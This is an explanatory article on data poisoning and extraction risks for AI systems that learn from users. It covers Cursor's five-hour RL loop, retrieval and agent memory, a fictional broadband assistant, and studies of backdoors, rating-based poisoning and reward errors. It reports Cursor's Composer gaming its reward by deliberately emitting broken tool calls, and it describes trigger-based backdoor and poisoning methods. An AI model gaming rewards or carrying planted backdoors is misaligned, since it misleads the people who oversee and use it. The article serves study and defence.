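# Security risks of AI models that learn from user-supplied material: poisoning, extraction and defences

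## How can a deployed model learn from what users give it?

Data poisoning and extraction are two kinds of attack on AI systems that learn from their users. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in what a system learns from, so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. In extraction, an attacker uses prompts to recover material the system learned or stored, which may include text other users typed. Chatbots, coding tools and AI agents take in text from millions of strangers every day, and their exposure to these attacks depends on where each system keeps that text and for how long.

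### Weights and context

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that produces text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. An enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, determines which token comes next. The weights start random, and training adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers that people wrote.

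Preference tuning usually follows. It makes responses that people rated well more likely and responses they rated badly less likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, describes the common method. People compare responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to predict which response they would prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

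All of this changes the weights. But a model's answer also depends on its context, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the surrounding software has added. The same weights can therefore produce different answers in different contexts. Chatbots that seem to remember their users mostly work this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude's memory of a user's earlier chats is stored in a separate database, which the model reads much as it would an attached file. Praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights.

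Developers normally freeze the weights at release. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old abilities abruptly when it trains on something new. So most providers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' work and release a new version every few months. User material still enters training, but late and in bulk. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists the routes for its consumer products in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*: chats and coding sessions that users allow it to train on, anything users send through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and conversations that its systems flag for safety review.

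### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, runs a much faster cycle. Its Composer model is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as reading a programmer's files, running commands and editing code. The company post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor uses everyday interactions with Composer to train it.

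1. Cursor serves the current version to its users, and software in the editor records how they respond to what the model does.
2. Data pipelines collect billions of tokens of these interactions and convert the users' responses into rewards, numbers that score the model's actions.
3. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights in light of the rewards, and applies the change.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites, including one called CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
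5. If the results are good, the new version goes out to users and begins to generate the data for the next round.

A round takes about five hours, so the model can change several times in a day.

The post does not spell out Composer's reward, but Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified one for an earlier Cursor model that suggests a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* − 0.25. Training on this reward therefore favours suggestions with better than a one-in-four chance of acceptance and silence otherwise. The update itself follows a standard result, the policy gradient theorem:

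$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta)\; R(s,a)\right]$$

Here θ is the weights, π is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward and *J* is the average reward. The update makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward it earned. The formula holds only if the actions came from the version now in training, so Cursor hurries because last week's model would supply the wrong samples. *R* comes from users, so a user who set out to manipulate ratings would directly affect the update.

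Cursor tested updates to Composer 1.5 by giving some users the new version and others the old. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and Cursor published no sample sizes, but the results come from live use, which laboratory benchmarks often predict poorly.

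The loop also went wrong twice without an attacker. Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by emitting a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The second, less obvious problem was that Composer drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Without intervention, the rate of editing would have collapsed, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

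Jackson and colleagues argue that live training is harder to cheat than a benchmark because real users complain, so each trick effectively produces a bug report. That is true if the reward captures what users want. In both cases it did not, and an engineer had to notice the problem before it was fixed. Ordinary training exposed these gaps between the reward and its purpose by accident, so someone who looks for them deliberately has an advantage.

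Cursor trains only on data from users who have turned Privacy Mode off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. This limits whose code Cursor collects but does little to stop attackers, who can turn Privacy Mode off themselves.

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on users' follow-up messages, without ratings. Their method shows a model the follow-up message and measures how the probability of each token in its original answer changes. It then penalises tokens that became less likely and reinforces those that became more likely. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark they ran. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Companies usually discard follow-up messages,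 but if they stopped, any reply to a chatbot could be used for training.

### Retrieval stores and agent memory

A learning channel is a route by which user-supplied material affects a model's later behaviour. One channel is retraining, which changes the model's weights, whether it happens every few months or every five hours. The other two change what the model reads.

A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which software copies relevant passages into a model's context. The software typically cuts documents into chunks and computes an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. When a question arrives, the software finds the chunks whose embeddings are nearest to the question's and adds them to the context beside it. Cursor indexes a customer's codebase with embeddings, and says that it discards the plain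 text after computing them but may keep the embeddings and file names. A chatbot that searches the web does much the same thing, with the internet as its store.

Agent memory consists of notes that an AI agent writes for itself and reads in later sessions. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, from July 2026, describes a "field guide" that Cursor's agents maintained under a fixed line limit. Every new agent received the guide at startup, so one agent's surprising discovery could save the next one time even though the model's weights were frozen.

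*Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, from the data company Snowflake, demonstrates a design in which one user's complaint changes another user's answer. A user asks a sales agent how many orders the firm had in 2025, gets 11,450, and clicks thumbs-down with the comment that the count looks too high. A model reads the complaint alongside the record of the agent's work and drafts a note suggesting that the count may include test orders. A human owner confirms the note, and the system stores it. Later a different user asks about the first half of 2026, and the agent correctly answers 5,451. Without the note it would have said 5,734. The model's weights do not change. The human reviewer is the only safeguard against one user's comment distorting the figures everyone else gets, and not every design includes one.

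The channels have begun to merge, as new methods train what a model learns in use into its weights. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had a model write notes on lessons from its own attempts at two simple puzzle games, then trained it to behave without the notes as it had with them. Google Research published a "sleep" method in October 2026 that, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, uses a scheduled offline phase to move what a model picked up during use into its long-term weights. Both are research methods so far, but in a product built on them, a bad note could become a lasting part of the model's behaviour.

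| Channel | Who can write to it | Whom a change affects | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Users whose chats, ratings or actions enter the training data | Everyone who uses the new version | Until later training overrides it | Go back to an earlier version, or retrain without the material |
| Retrieval store | Anyone who can add or edit a document in it | Anyone whose question brings up the passage | As long as the document stays | Delete the document |
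| Agent memory | The agent, and so anyone whose text the agent takes in | One user if the notes are private, every later session if agents share them | Until someone deletes the note or the agent rewrites it | Delete the note, and whatever the agent wrote on the strength of it |

The last column matters most when something goes wrong, because staff can find and remove entries in a store or a notebook, but weights have no entries to remove. For example, Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to keep a deleted chat out of future training, but the chat remains in training runs already in progress and in models that have finished training.

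### Integrity and confidentiality

The security of such a system depends on integrity, meaning that it behaves as its makers intended, and confidentiality, meaning that it does not reveal what people gave it. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker. For leaks they prefer the term privacy, as is usual in their field, and they include documents in a retrieval store as well as training data. They add availability, meaning whether people can get any useful service from the system.

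Poisoning is mainly an attack on integrity. Its scale is measured by the poisoning budget, the number or share of learned items that the attacker controls. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs control over what the system learns and, later, over what it receives, but the backdoor stays hidden in ordinary use.

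Extraction is an attack on confidentiality. When the target is the weights, it relies on memorisation, which means that a model retains particular training examples closely enough to reproduce them. Models retain some training text even though, as Anthropic points out, they do not store text like a database. An extractor is in the weakest position with output-only access, which allows them to send prompts and read generated text but not to see probabilities or weights. Every chatbot customer has at least this much access.

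A cascade is a chain in which one successful attack enables another or spreads from one system to the next. For example, planted material might cause a system to reveal information that ordinary prompting never would.

Prompt injection is closely related to poisoning. Language models receive instructions and data through the same stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in data, such as a web page the model is summarising. If the effect ends with the session, the attack is only injection. It becomes poisoning when the material ends up somewhere that later sessions draw on. A document in a shared store can be both, because it injects instructions into each session that reads it and contaminates the store as a whole. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, makes a similar distinction. It uses the phrase "persistent worlds"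 for systems in which one user's input is not isolated from other users' sessions, either because the model trains continuously or because it takes in material that outsiders control.

Poisoning is older than chatbots. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. In the mid-2010s, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to retrain Gmail's filter in their favour. Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, expecting it to improve through conversation, and withdrew it within a day. In a post reproduced in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), the company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Vassilev and colleagues list Tay as the first real-world poisoning of an AI system, but Microsoft never explained the mechanism. PCWorld reported a common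 belief that users had told the bot to repeat after them. If so, at least some of the damage came from Tay repeating users' words, not learning from them.

### A support assistant with all three channels

Suppose a fictional broadband company called Fenwick runs an AI assistant for its customers. Each of Fenwick's practices has a counterpart among the systems above. The assistant is a language model from an outside supplier. It can look up accounts, grant small credits, and pass jobs to a second AI agent that schedules engineers.

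Every Sunday night Fenwick fine-tunes the model on the week's chats, taking into account customers' ratings and whether a customer came back with the same complaint within three days. Any customer can therefore influence the model that every customer uses from Monday morning. The assistant also draws on a retrieval store, which holds help articles by Fenwick's staff and threads from the public customer forum, where anybody with an email address can post. It receives passages from both sources in the same form. Finally, the assistant keeps notes. After each chat it adds a few lines to that customer's file, and when a fix looks generally useful, it also adds a line to a shared guide that it loads at the start of every conversation.

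Suppose a user submits the false statement that Fenwick handles refunds through a phone number that actually belongs to a fraudster. If it were posted on the forum, it could reach customers within minutes, but only those who ask about refunds. If it were saved in one customer's file, it would reach only that customer. If it were added to the shared guide, it would be included in every conversation, whatever the subject. If it came in through the ratings, it would have no effect until Sunday, and thousands of honest chats could dilute its influence.

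Customers may also give the assistant information that is true but private. For example, a customer explains that she has moved out to get away from a former partner, and gives her new address so that an engineer can call. The chat goes into Sunday's training data, and the assistant writes the address into her file. If it selects her wiring problem as a useful example, some of her story may also end up in the shared guide. Once Fenwick's staff know about the leak, they can delete the address from the file and the guide in a minute. To remove it from the weights, they would have to restore the previous Sunday's model and lose a week of legitimate learning, or a month's worth if the leak took a month to surface.

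## Can one user change what the model tells everyone else?

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user's ratings could change what small open models tell everybody. The attack worked much better on habits, such as writing careless code, than on facts. Developers who train on feedback have mostly assumed that one customer's ratings could not get a false claim, such as the fraudster's refund number at Fenwick, into a model. They expected other users' ratings to outweigh one person's, and they expected ratings to affect a model's tone more than its knowledge. The study tested both assumptions.

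### An attacker with only prompts and ratings

Most earlier research on poisoning preference tuning gave the attacker control of both the prompt and the model's response, which a corrupt contractor might have but a customer does not. Each record a customer adds to the training data contains a prompt *x*, a response *y*, and a rating *f*, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The customer chooses *x* and *f*, and the model produces *y*.

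The attacker has to get the model to make the false claim before rewarding it. Hillel and colleagues did this by asking the model to choose at random between an honest answer and a false one. The simulated attacker gave false answers a thumbs-up and honest ones a thumbs-down. In one experiment, the false claim was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle, when no such animal exists.

Models often comply with this request, perhaps because it doesn't look harmful. GPT-5 gave the false option in 43% of samples, and the open model Qwen 2.5-7B did so in about 47%. Zephyr-7B, the open model in the main experiments, included it in 68% of responses, sometimes surrounded by extra text.

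### Why the false answer has to be a toss-up

Hillel and colleagues mostly trained with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a form of preference tuning that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each response. Training adjusts the weights θ to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)]\big)\right], \qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

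The log-ratio, *r*, is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the model in training, π_θ, and its probability under a reference model, π_ref, which is normally a frozen copy from before this round of training. It is zero if training has left the response as likely as it was, and positive if training has made it more likely. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply the loss reacts, and *z*₀ measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall. After a thumbs-up, the loss falls as *r* rises, so training makes the response more likely. After a thumbs-down, the opposite happens.

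Suppose the model already gives the false answer 99% of the time. No probability can exceed 1, so the log-ratio cannot rise above log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, and another thumbs-up has almost no effect. If the answer starts at 50%, the log-ratio can reach log 2, or about 0.69. If it starts at one in a million, the log-ratio can reach about 13.8, but the attacker would need a million prompts on average to see the answer once and be able to rate it.

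A simplified case with only two possible answers shows where the attacker does best. Let *p* be the probability of the false answer, and let training move the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A small rise in the log-odds increases log *p* at a rate of 1 − *p* and decreases log(1 − *p*) at a rate of *p*. With probability *p* the false answer comes up, and a thumbs-up pushes the log-odds upwards with strength 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* the honest answer comes up, and a thumbs-down pushes them in the same direction with strength *p*. The average push per prompt is therefore

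$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

apart from a factor that is the same for every example when training begins. The push is zero if the false answer is impossible or certain, and greatest at *p* = ½. At *p* = 0.01 it is about 25 times weaker than at the peak. A request for a random choice puts the model close to the best point for the attacker.

Hillel and colleagues explain this slightly differently, as a search for prompts where the log-ratio starts near zero. But if the model in training begins as a copy of the reference, the log-ratio starts at zero for every response. Responses differ instead in how often they occur and how far the ratio can still move.

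The attacker also needs the learned behavior to carry over to other users' prompts, since those users will never ask for a random choice. In a stronger version of the attack, the prompt ends with an ordinary question whose answer the attacker wants to corrupt, such as what a wag is. The thumbs-up then reinforces the false answer in a context that contains the question other people will ask.

### What 200 poisoned ratings changed

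The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 feedback examples. Of these, 200 (10%) imitated the attacker's ratings and 1,800 came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. Hillel and colleagues planted an invented animal and false financial news (for example, that the S&P 500 had fallen 9% in a day). They also planted a habit of writing code that connects to a website without checking its security certificate, which can let an eavesdropper intercept the traffic.

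They tested each in two ways. In one, the model chose between a healthy and a poisoned answer, and in the other it answered an open question and a second model, GPT-4o, judged whether the answer showed the effect of the poisoning.

| Planted material | Poisoned answers when choosing between two | Poisoned answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 51%, or 65% with the real question in the attacker's prompt (5% before) | Little or no effect |
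| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, trained with DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |

The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but 51% is about what random guessing would produce on a question with two options. The attack removed the model's preference for the true answer without giving it much preference for the false one. At 65%, the model leaned moderately towards the false answer. The rate for financial news started higher because small models often make things up about markets, so part of the 80.7% reflects a weakness that existed before the attack.

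None of this showed up on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge and reasoning across many school and university subjects, where scores stayed within a few points of their previous level. A developer who ran only broad benchmarks before release would see nothing wrong.

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary feedback for the financial news. A hundred poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and when they diluted the poison with 10,000 clean examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, while ordinary feedback pushes in mostly unrelated directions and so does not cancel the effect. This seems plausible for their data, but feedback from a general dataset would rarely mention the subject of the poison. Fenwick's customers talk about refunds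 every day, and their chats would contain the right procedure, so honest feedback on the same subject might counter the poison better than a large amount of general feedback.

### Where the attack failed

The model mostly did not repeat the invented facts when asked open questions, which are closer to what ordinary users ask. Hillel and colleagues made 45 runs across ten mixtures of poisoned and clean feedback. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model returned to its original answers about animals and markets. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Half of all feedback is far more than any one customer could supply.

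Hillel and colleagues expect that enough poisoning would close the gap, but the 16% is weak evidence for that. When a question lists the false answer as an option, the model only has to prefer it, whereas in an open answer it has to produce the claim unprompted, despite what it learned in pre-training.

This problem did not arise with the insecure code because the model could already write it. Code that skips the certificate check is common on the internet, so a model trained on a lot of code will sometimes produce it. The ratings only had to make the model choose the insecure version more often. Hillel and colleagues also say that it is easier to make a model favour one of its existing behaviours than to teach it a new concept that contradicts what it knows.

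The results with DPO (direct preference optimization) were weak too. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. With the same data, the poisoned answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues describe this as comparable to KTO and conclude that the vulnerability does not depend on the training method. The effect is in the same direction, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%, and the result is better read as a small effect in one experiment.

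Other attacks on DPO have had widely varying success. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who wrote both responses in 10% of the training pairs so that the model would speak negatively about AI whenever a trigger topic came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on Pythia-2.8B and 7% on Qwen2.5-7B. *DPOison-VL* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text. Carefully selected pairs making up 2% of the data taught these models to mislead people about how healthy junk food is, succeeding in 97% of tests on a 2-billion-parameter model and 87% on an 8-billion-parameter one. DPO is therefore no defence against someone who can write and select the pairs, though someone who can only rate the model's own responses has much less control over the training data.

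### From a small open model to a commercial one

Hillel and colleagues retrained models of about 7 billion parameters, but commercial chatbots are much larger and have safeguards that outsiders cannot inspect. Their trial with GPT-5 covered only the first step, in which the model produces the false answer. They had no way to retrain GPT-5 on the ratings. They also built the attacker's records themselves and did not run the attack against a live product.

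How a company uses its ratings may matter more than the size of its model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained models to predict which responses users would like. They decided against training the chatbot directly on these predictions because users often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer instead of an earlier, useful clarifying question. Users also tended to click it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers now use the predictions only as an extra score when they rank several candidate responses and pick the best. They did this for quality, but it also limits what an attacker can do, because a dishonest thumbs-up can shift the ranking only a little and never directly rewards a response.

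Other products use people's reactions more directly, as Cursor does with the rewards it collects for its five-hour cycle. An attack on such a system would probably look more like the insecure code than the wag. One person is unlikely to make a frontier chatbot start describing an imaginary animal, but a coding assistant could more plausibly drift towards writing sloppy code by default, since the model can already write it and each instance looks like an ordinary mistake.

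It is harder to tell whether the attack would work on a popular product. In the main experiments, the attacker supplied a tenth of the feedback, far more than any single customer of such a product does. If the attack depends on that share, other users' feedback protects the model, but if it depends on the number of poisoned examples, a few hundred clicks may be enough however many other people are clicking.

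### How much poison is enough?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied this at the largest scale so far in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pre-trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using the usual ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so larger models got more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would produce nonsense when the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

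The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise passed 200 in models of every size, and with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no noticeable difference.

The share for the 13-billion-parameter model is tiny. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The model trained on 260 billion:

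$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%$$

Earlier experiments assumed an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For this model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would take an organised campaign, whereas one person could write 250.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern, and it is closer to what a company does when it trains on chats. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. In the formula they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely rises as the dataset grows. The training settings mattered more. The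 learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights, and cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, because there are more places to plant material and the amount needed stays about the same. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an attack planted a fixed string for coding agents to produce. Its success rate rose with model size from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters in every configuration, with no sign of levelling off. Even the largest of these models is very small by commercial standards, and the experiment did not cover planted behaviour that adapts to its surroundings.

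The same caution applies to the figure of 250 documents, which people often quote as if it held for any attack on any model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the target in the pre-training experiments was gibberish. Gibberish is easy to teach, and teaching a model to steal data or follow a complicated policy may take more documents. The largest model tested was also much smaller than a frontier system. Nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a sophisticated behaviour in a current commercial model, and Souly and colleagues make no such claim.

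In at least one reported case, a single person affected a widely used model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden behaviours in AI systems, describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, was then trained on the text, and users could exploit it to get past the model's safety rules. The report's source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so this is the attacker's own account. If it is accurate, an outsider's text passed through a major developer's data collection and affected the finished model.

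### When clean data makes the poison stronger

These experiments suggest that clean data doesn't dilute poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it strengthens it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, named after the belief that remedies grow stronger with dilution, they instructed a model to speak only German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists, it still answered in English, even to Michael.

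But adding 100,000 similar lists, written for users with other names or no name and without the German instruction, made the model answer Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect. With 30,000 lists in total, the backdoor was strongest, at about 59%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and absent when all of them were.

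Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a series of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always appear together, so the lists do not show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which the test questions, such as a request for a short story, do not involve. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name can explain the difference, and the name can appear in any conversation.

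The same thing happened with other material, such as outdated bird names. Fine-tuning on these can make a model talk as if it lived in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues attached 600 such names to a user called Michael, and adding modern bird names for other users raised the share of 19th-century answers to Michael from about 8% to 72%. The effect still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. It is strongest when the clean data closely resembles the poison apart from the trigger, and unrelated data weakens it.

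Training a test model on a suspicious batch of user data may not reveal a backdoor, because the batch may look harmless alone and create one only when combined with the rest of the week's chats. At Fenwick, dilution could help an attacker who always includes the same odd phrase, because thousands of other customers' similar conversations without the phrase would make the poison more effective.

### Does the poison survive later training?

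A poisoned model usually gets more training both before and after people start using it, and Souly and colleagues found that this often weakens the attack. When they concentrated the poison at the start of fine-tuning, continued training on clean examples eventually reduced the attack's success to almost nothing. They also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 250 training steps almost removed it from a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

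The researchers stress that they never showed an attack surviving realistic training from beginning to end. They also cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, so results on small models may not apply to larger ones.

A weak or dormant backdoor can also come back. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned two or three training stages in a row. Their backdoor made Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. The first stage was fine-tuning on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Clean preference tuning then brought the rate close to zero, so an auditor who tested the final model would have concluded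 that the backdoor was gone.

Next they poisoned the preference data. In the version with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method), this meant corrupting the comparisons used to train the second model, which scores responses. Poisoning 5% of these comparisons did almost nothing by itself. Combined with the poisoned fine-tuning, which had also failed alone, it produced a strong attack on the larger models. The attack failed completely on the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

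The calculation for ratings suggests why. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does, so a corrupted scorer that rewards harmful answers cannot teach them to a model that always refuses. The earlier poison makes the model give some harmful answers, which the scorer can then reward. Sanderson and colleagues do not test this explanation directly, but they conclude that clean tuning switches the backdoor off without removing it.

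With DPO, the training pairs already contain the responses, so the attack doesn't depend on the model producing them, and the preference stage is more vulnerable by itself. On the smallest Qwen model, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave 92.8% success, while poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the earlier refusals gave 100%. Shifting more of the poison to the earlier stage was less effective, with 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the pairs giving 60.8%. Sanderson and colleagues treat these percentages as a shared budget, although they are shares of different datasets. Half a percent of the refusals is only about 22 examples, so a small number of early examples made a noticeable difference.

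The threat has limits. The combined attack used the same trigger at both stages. Two independent attackers with different triggers did not help each other much, and with PPO the fine-tuning attacker's trigger had no measurable effect on the final model, so strangers are unlikely to strengthen each other's attacks by accident. A clean round of DPO between the two stages removed most of the fine-tuning poison before a corrupted scorer could revive it. The attacker also wrote the poisoned examples, which is more control than a user has. But if a company fine-tunes on chats and learns from ratings, a customer reaches both stages from one account.

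### Poison in a stream of updates

A model that keeps learning may never have a final training stage with clean data. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studied poisoning in small image classifiers trained on a long sequence of categories, one group at a time, without keeping the earlier images. The attacker corrupted the data for a single group and knew nothing about the model or the rest of the sequence.

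In an experiment by Pawlak and colleagues, a classifier learned ten kinds of object, two at a time, and the attacker applied a standard distortion such as blur to every image of one kind in the third group. The attack cut final accuracy on the earlier groups from 62.3% to 43.8%, and on the later groups from 63.9% to 50.2%. When the classifier trained on all ten kinds at once, the same corruption changed accuracy on the untouched groups by less than half a percentage point, because the clean images of the other kinds kept the damage from spreading. When it learned the groups in sequence, it trained on the corrupted batch alone, and the resulting changes overwrote what it had learned before.

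Monitoring would not easily catch this, because developers of such systems normally check each update on examples held back from the same batch. If the batch is corrupt, so are the held-back examples, and the model will appear to perform well on them.

However, the experiments used small classifiers, which are very different from chatbots. The damage was less regular with a second training method, and some attacks on it did no harm to the other groups. The attacker also had to corrupt nearly all the images in the chosen categories, and the attack was much weaker when only 80% were corrupted. One customer could hardly supply that much of a week's data, unless the company trained separately on something rare, such as chats in a minority language. Mixing some stored old examples into each update also made the system behave more like one that trains on everything at once. A loop such as Cursor's,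 which trains each round on fresh interactions, partly resembles the vulnerable setup, but nobody has yet shown the same collapse in a large language model.

### When honest users supply the poison

Training in small steps creates another danger, because each update contains few examples, so each one counts for more. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed 127 simulated "lives" of small language models, some a year long. Every day the model attempted 30 tasks, and every night it trained on the attempts that a judge had marked as good. Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy what a customer describes. A model with 600 million parameters started at about 13 out of 100 on a fixed exam. When attempts were marked by their true outcome, its score reached 62 within a week and stayed there.

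Kongsilp then replaced the true outcome with the verdict of a judge, a separate model that read the customers' reactions. Some of the simulated customers were polite about failure, as people often are. One thanked the model warmly for trying and left without the shoes he had wanted, and the judge scored this as complete success. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three such goodbyes on the first night and learned to stop buying things. Its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

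Across all the experiments with this type of judge, seven lives learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the thirteen that did not, only one came close to scoring that low. It scored 6 and had never learned anything. A first night included at most six lessons, so one bad lesson could be most of what the model trained on. The constant-count result concerns triggers hidden in large datasets, so it does not cover this case, where a single misjudged attempt in a tiny update can do more visible damage.

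A stricter judge, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, misread 1.0% of polite failures, down from 15.8%. Four of its five lives did well for two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day, and by day 60 the average score had dropped to about 15. Kongsilp did not find out why. The models in all these experiments were very small, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase, so the exact numbers are probably a poor guide to larger systems.

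The more general problem appeared on a customer-service benchmark, where the model changed bookings and orders in a database that customers could not see. Customers sincerely thanked it for work it had not done. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate (1.7 billion parameters) over all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Training on true outcomes instead also lowered the rate, to 13%, so the mistaken thanks do not explain the whole decline.

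A rating can only reflect what the user knew at the time. A Fenwick customer who asks about a refund and receives the fraudster's number will probably thank the assistant before dialling it, and the thanks will go into Sunday's training as approval. Fenwick's three-day check would catch the wrong answer only if the customer came back to complain.

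## What training material can be recovered by prompting?

Fenwick's training data could cause harm even if none of it were malicious. In one of the week's chats, a customer gives the address she moved to after leaving her partner. Her former partner can open the same chat window, and he may wonder whether the right prompts would reveal her address. Researchers have used prompts to recover whole books, access keys for online services and a good deal of fine-tuning data from language models. None of these experiments used a company's real chat logs, so any conclusion about Fenwick is an inference from other material.

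### Why a model retains some of its training text

Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and the general patterns of language are enough to predict most text. A person's house number follows no such pattern, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. But a single example changes the weights very little, so a model usually cannot reproduce a detail that appeared only once in its training data.

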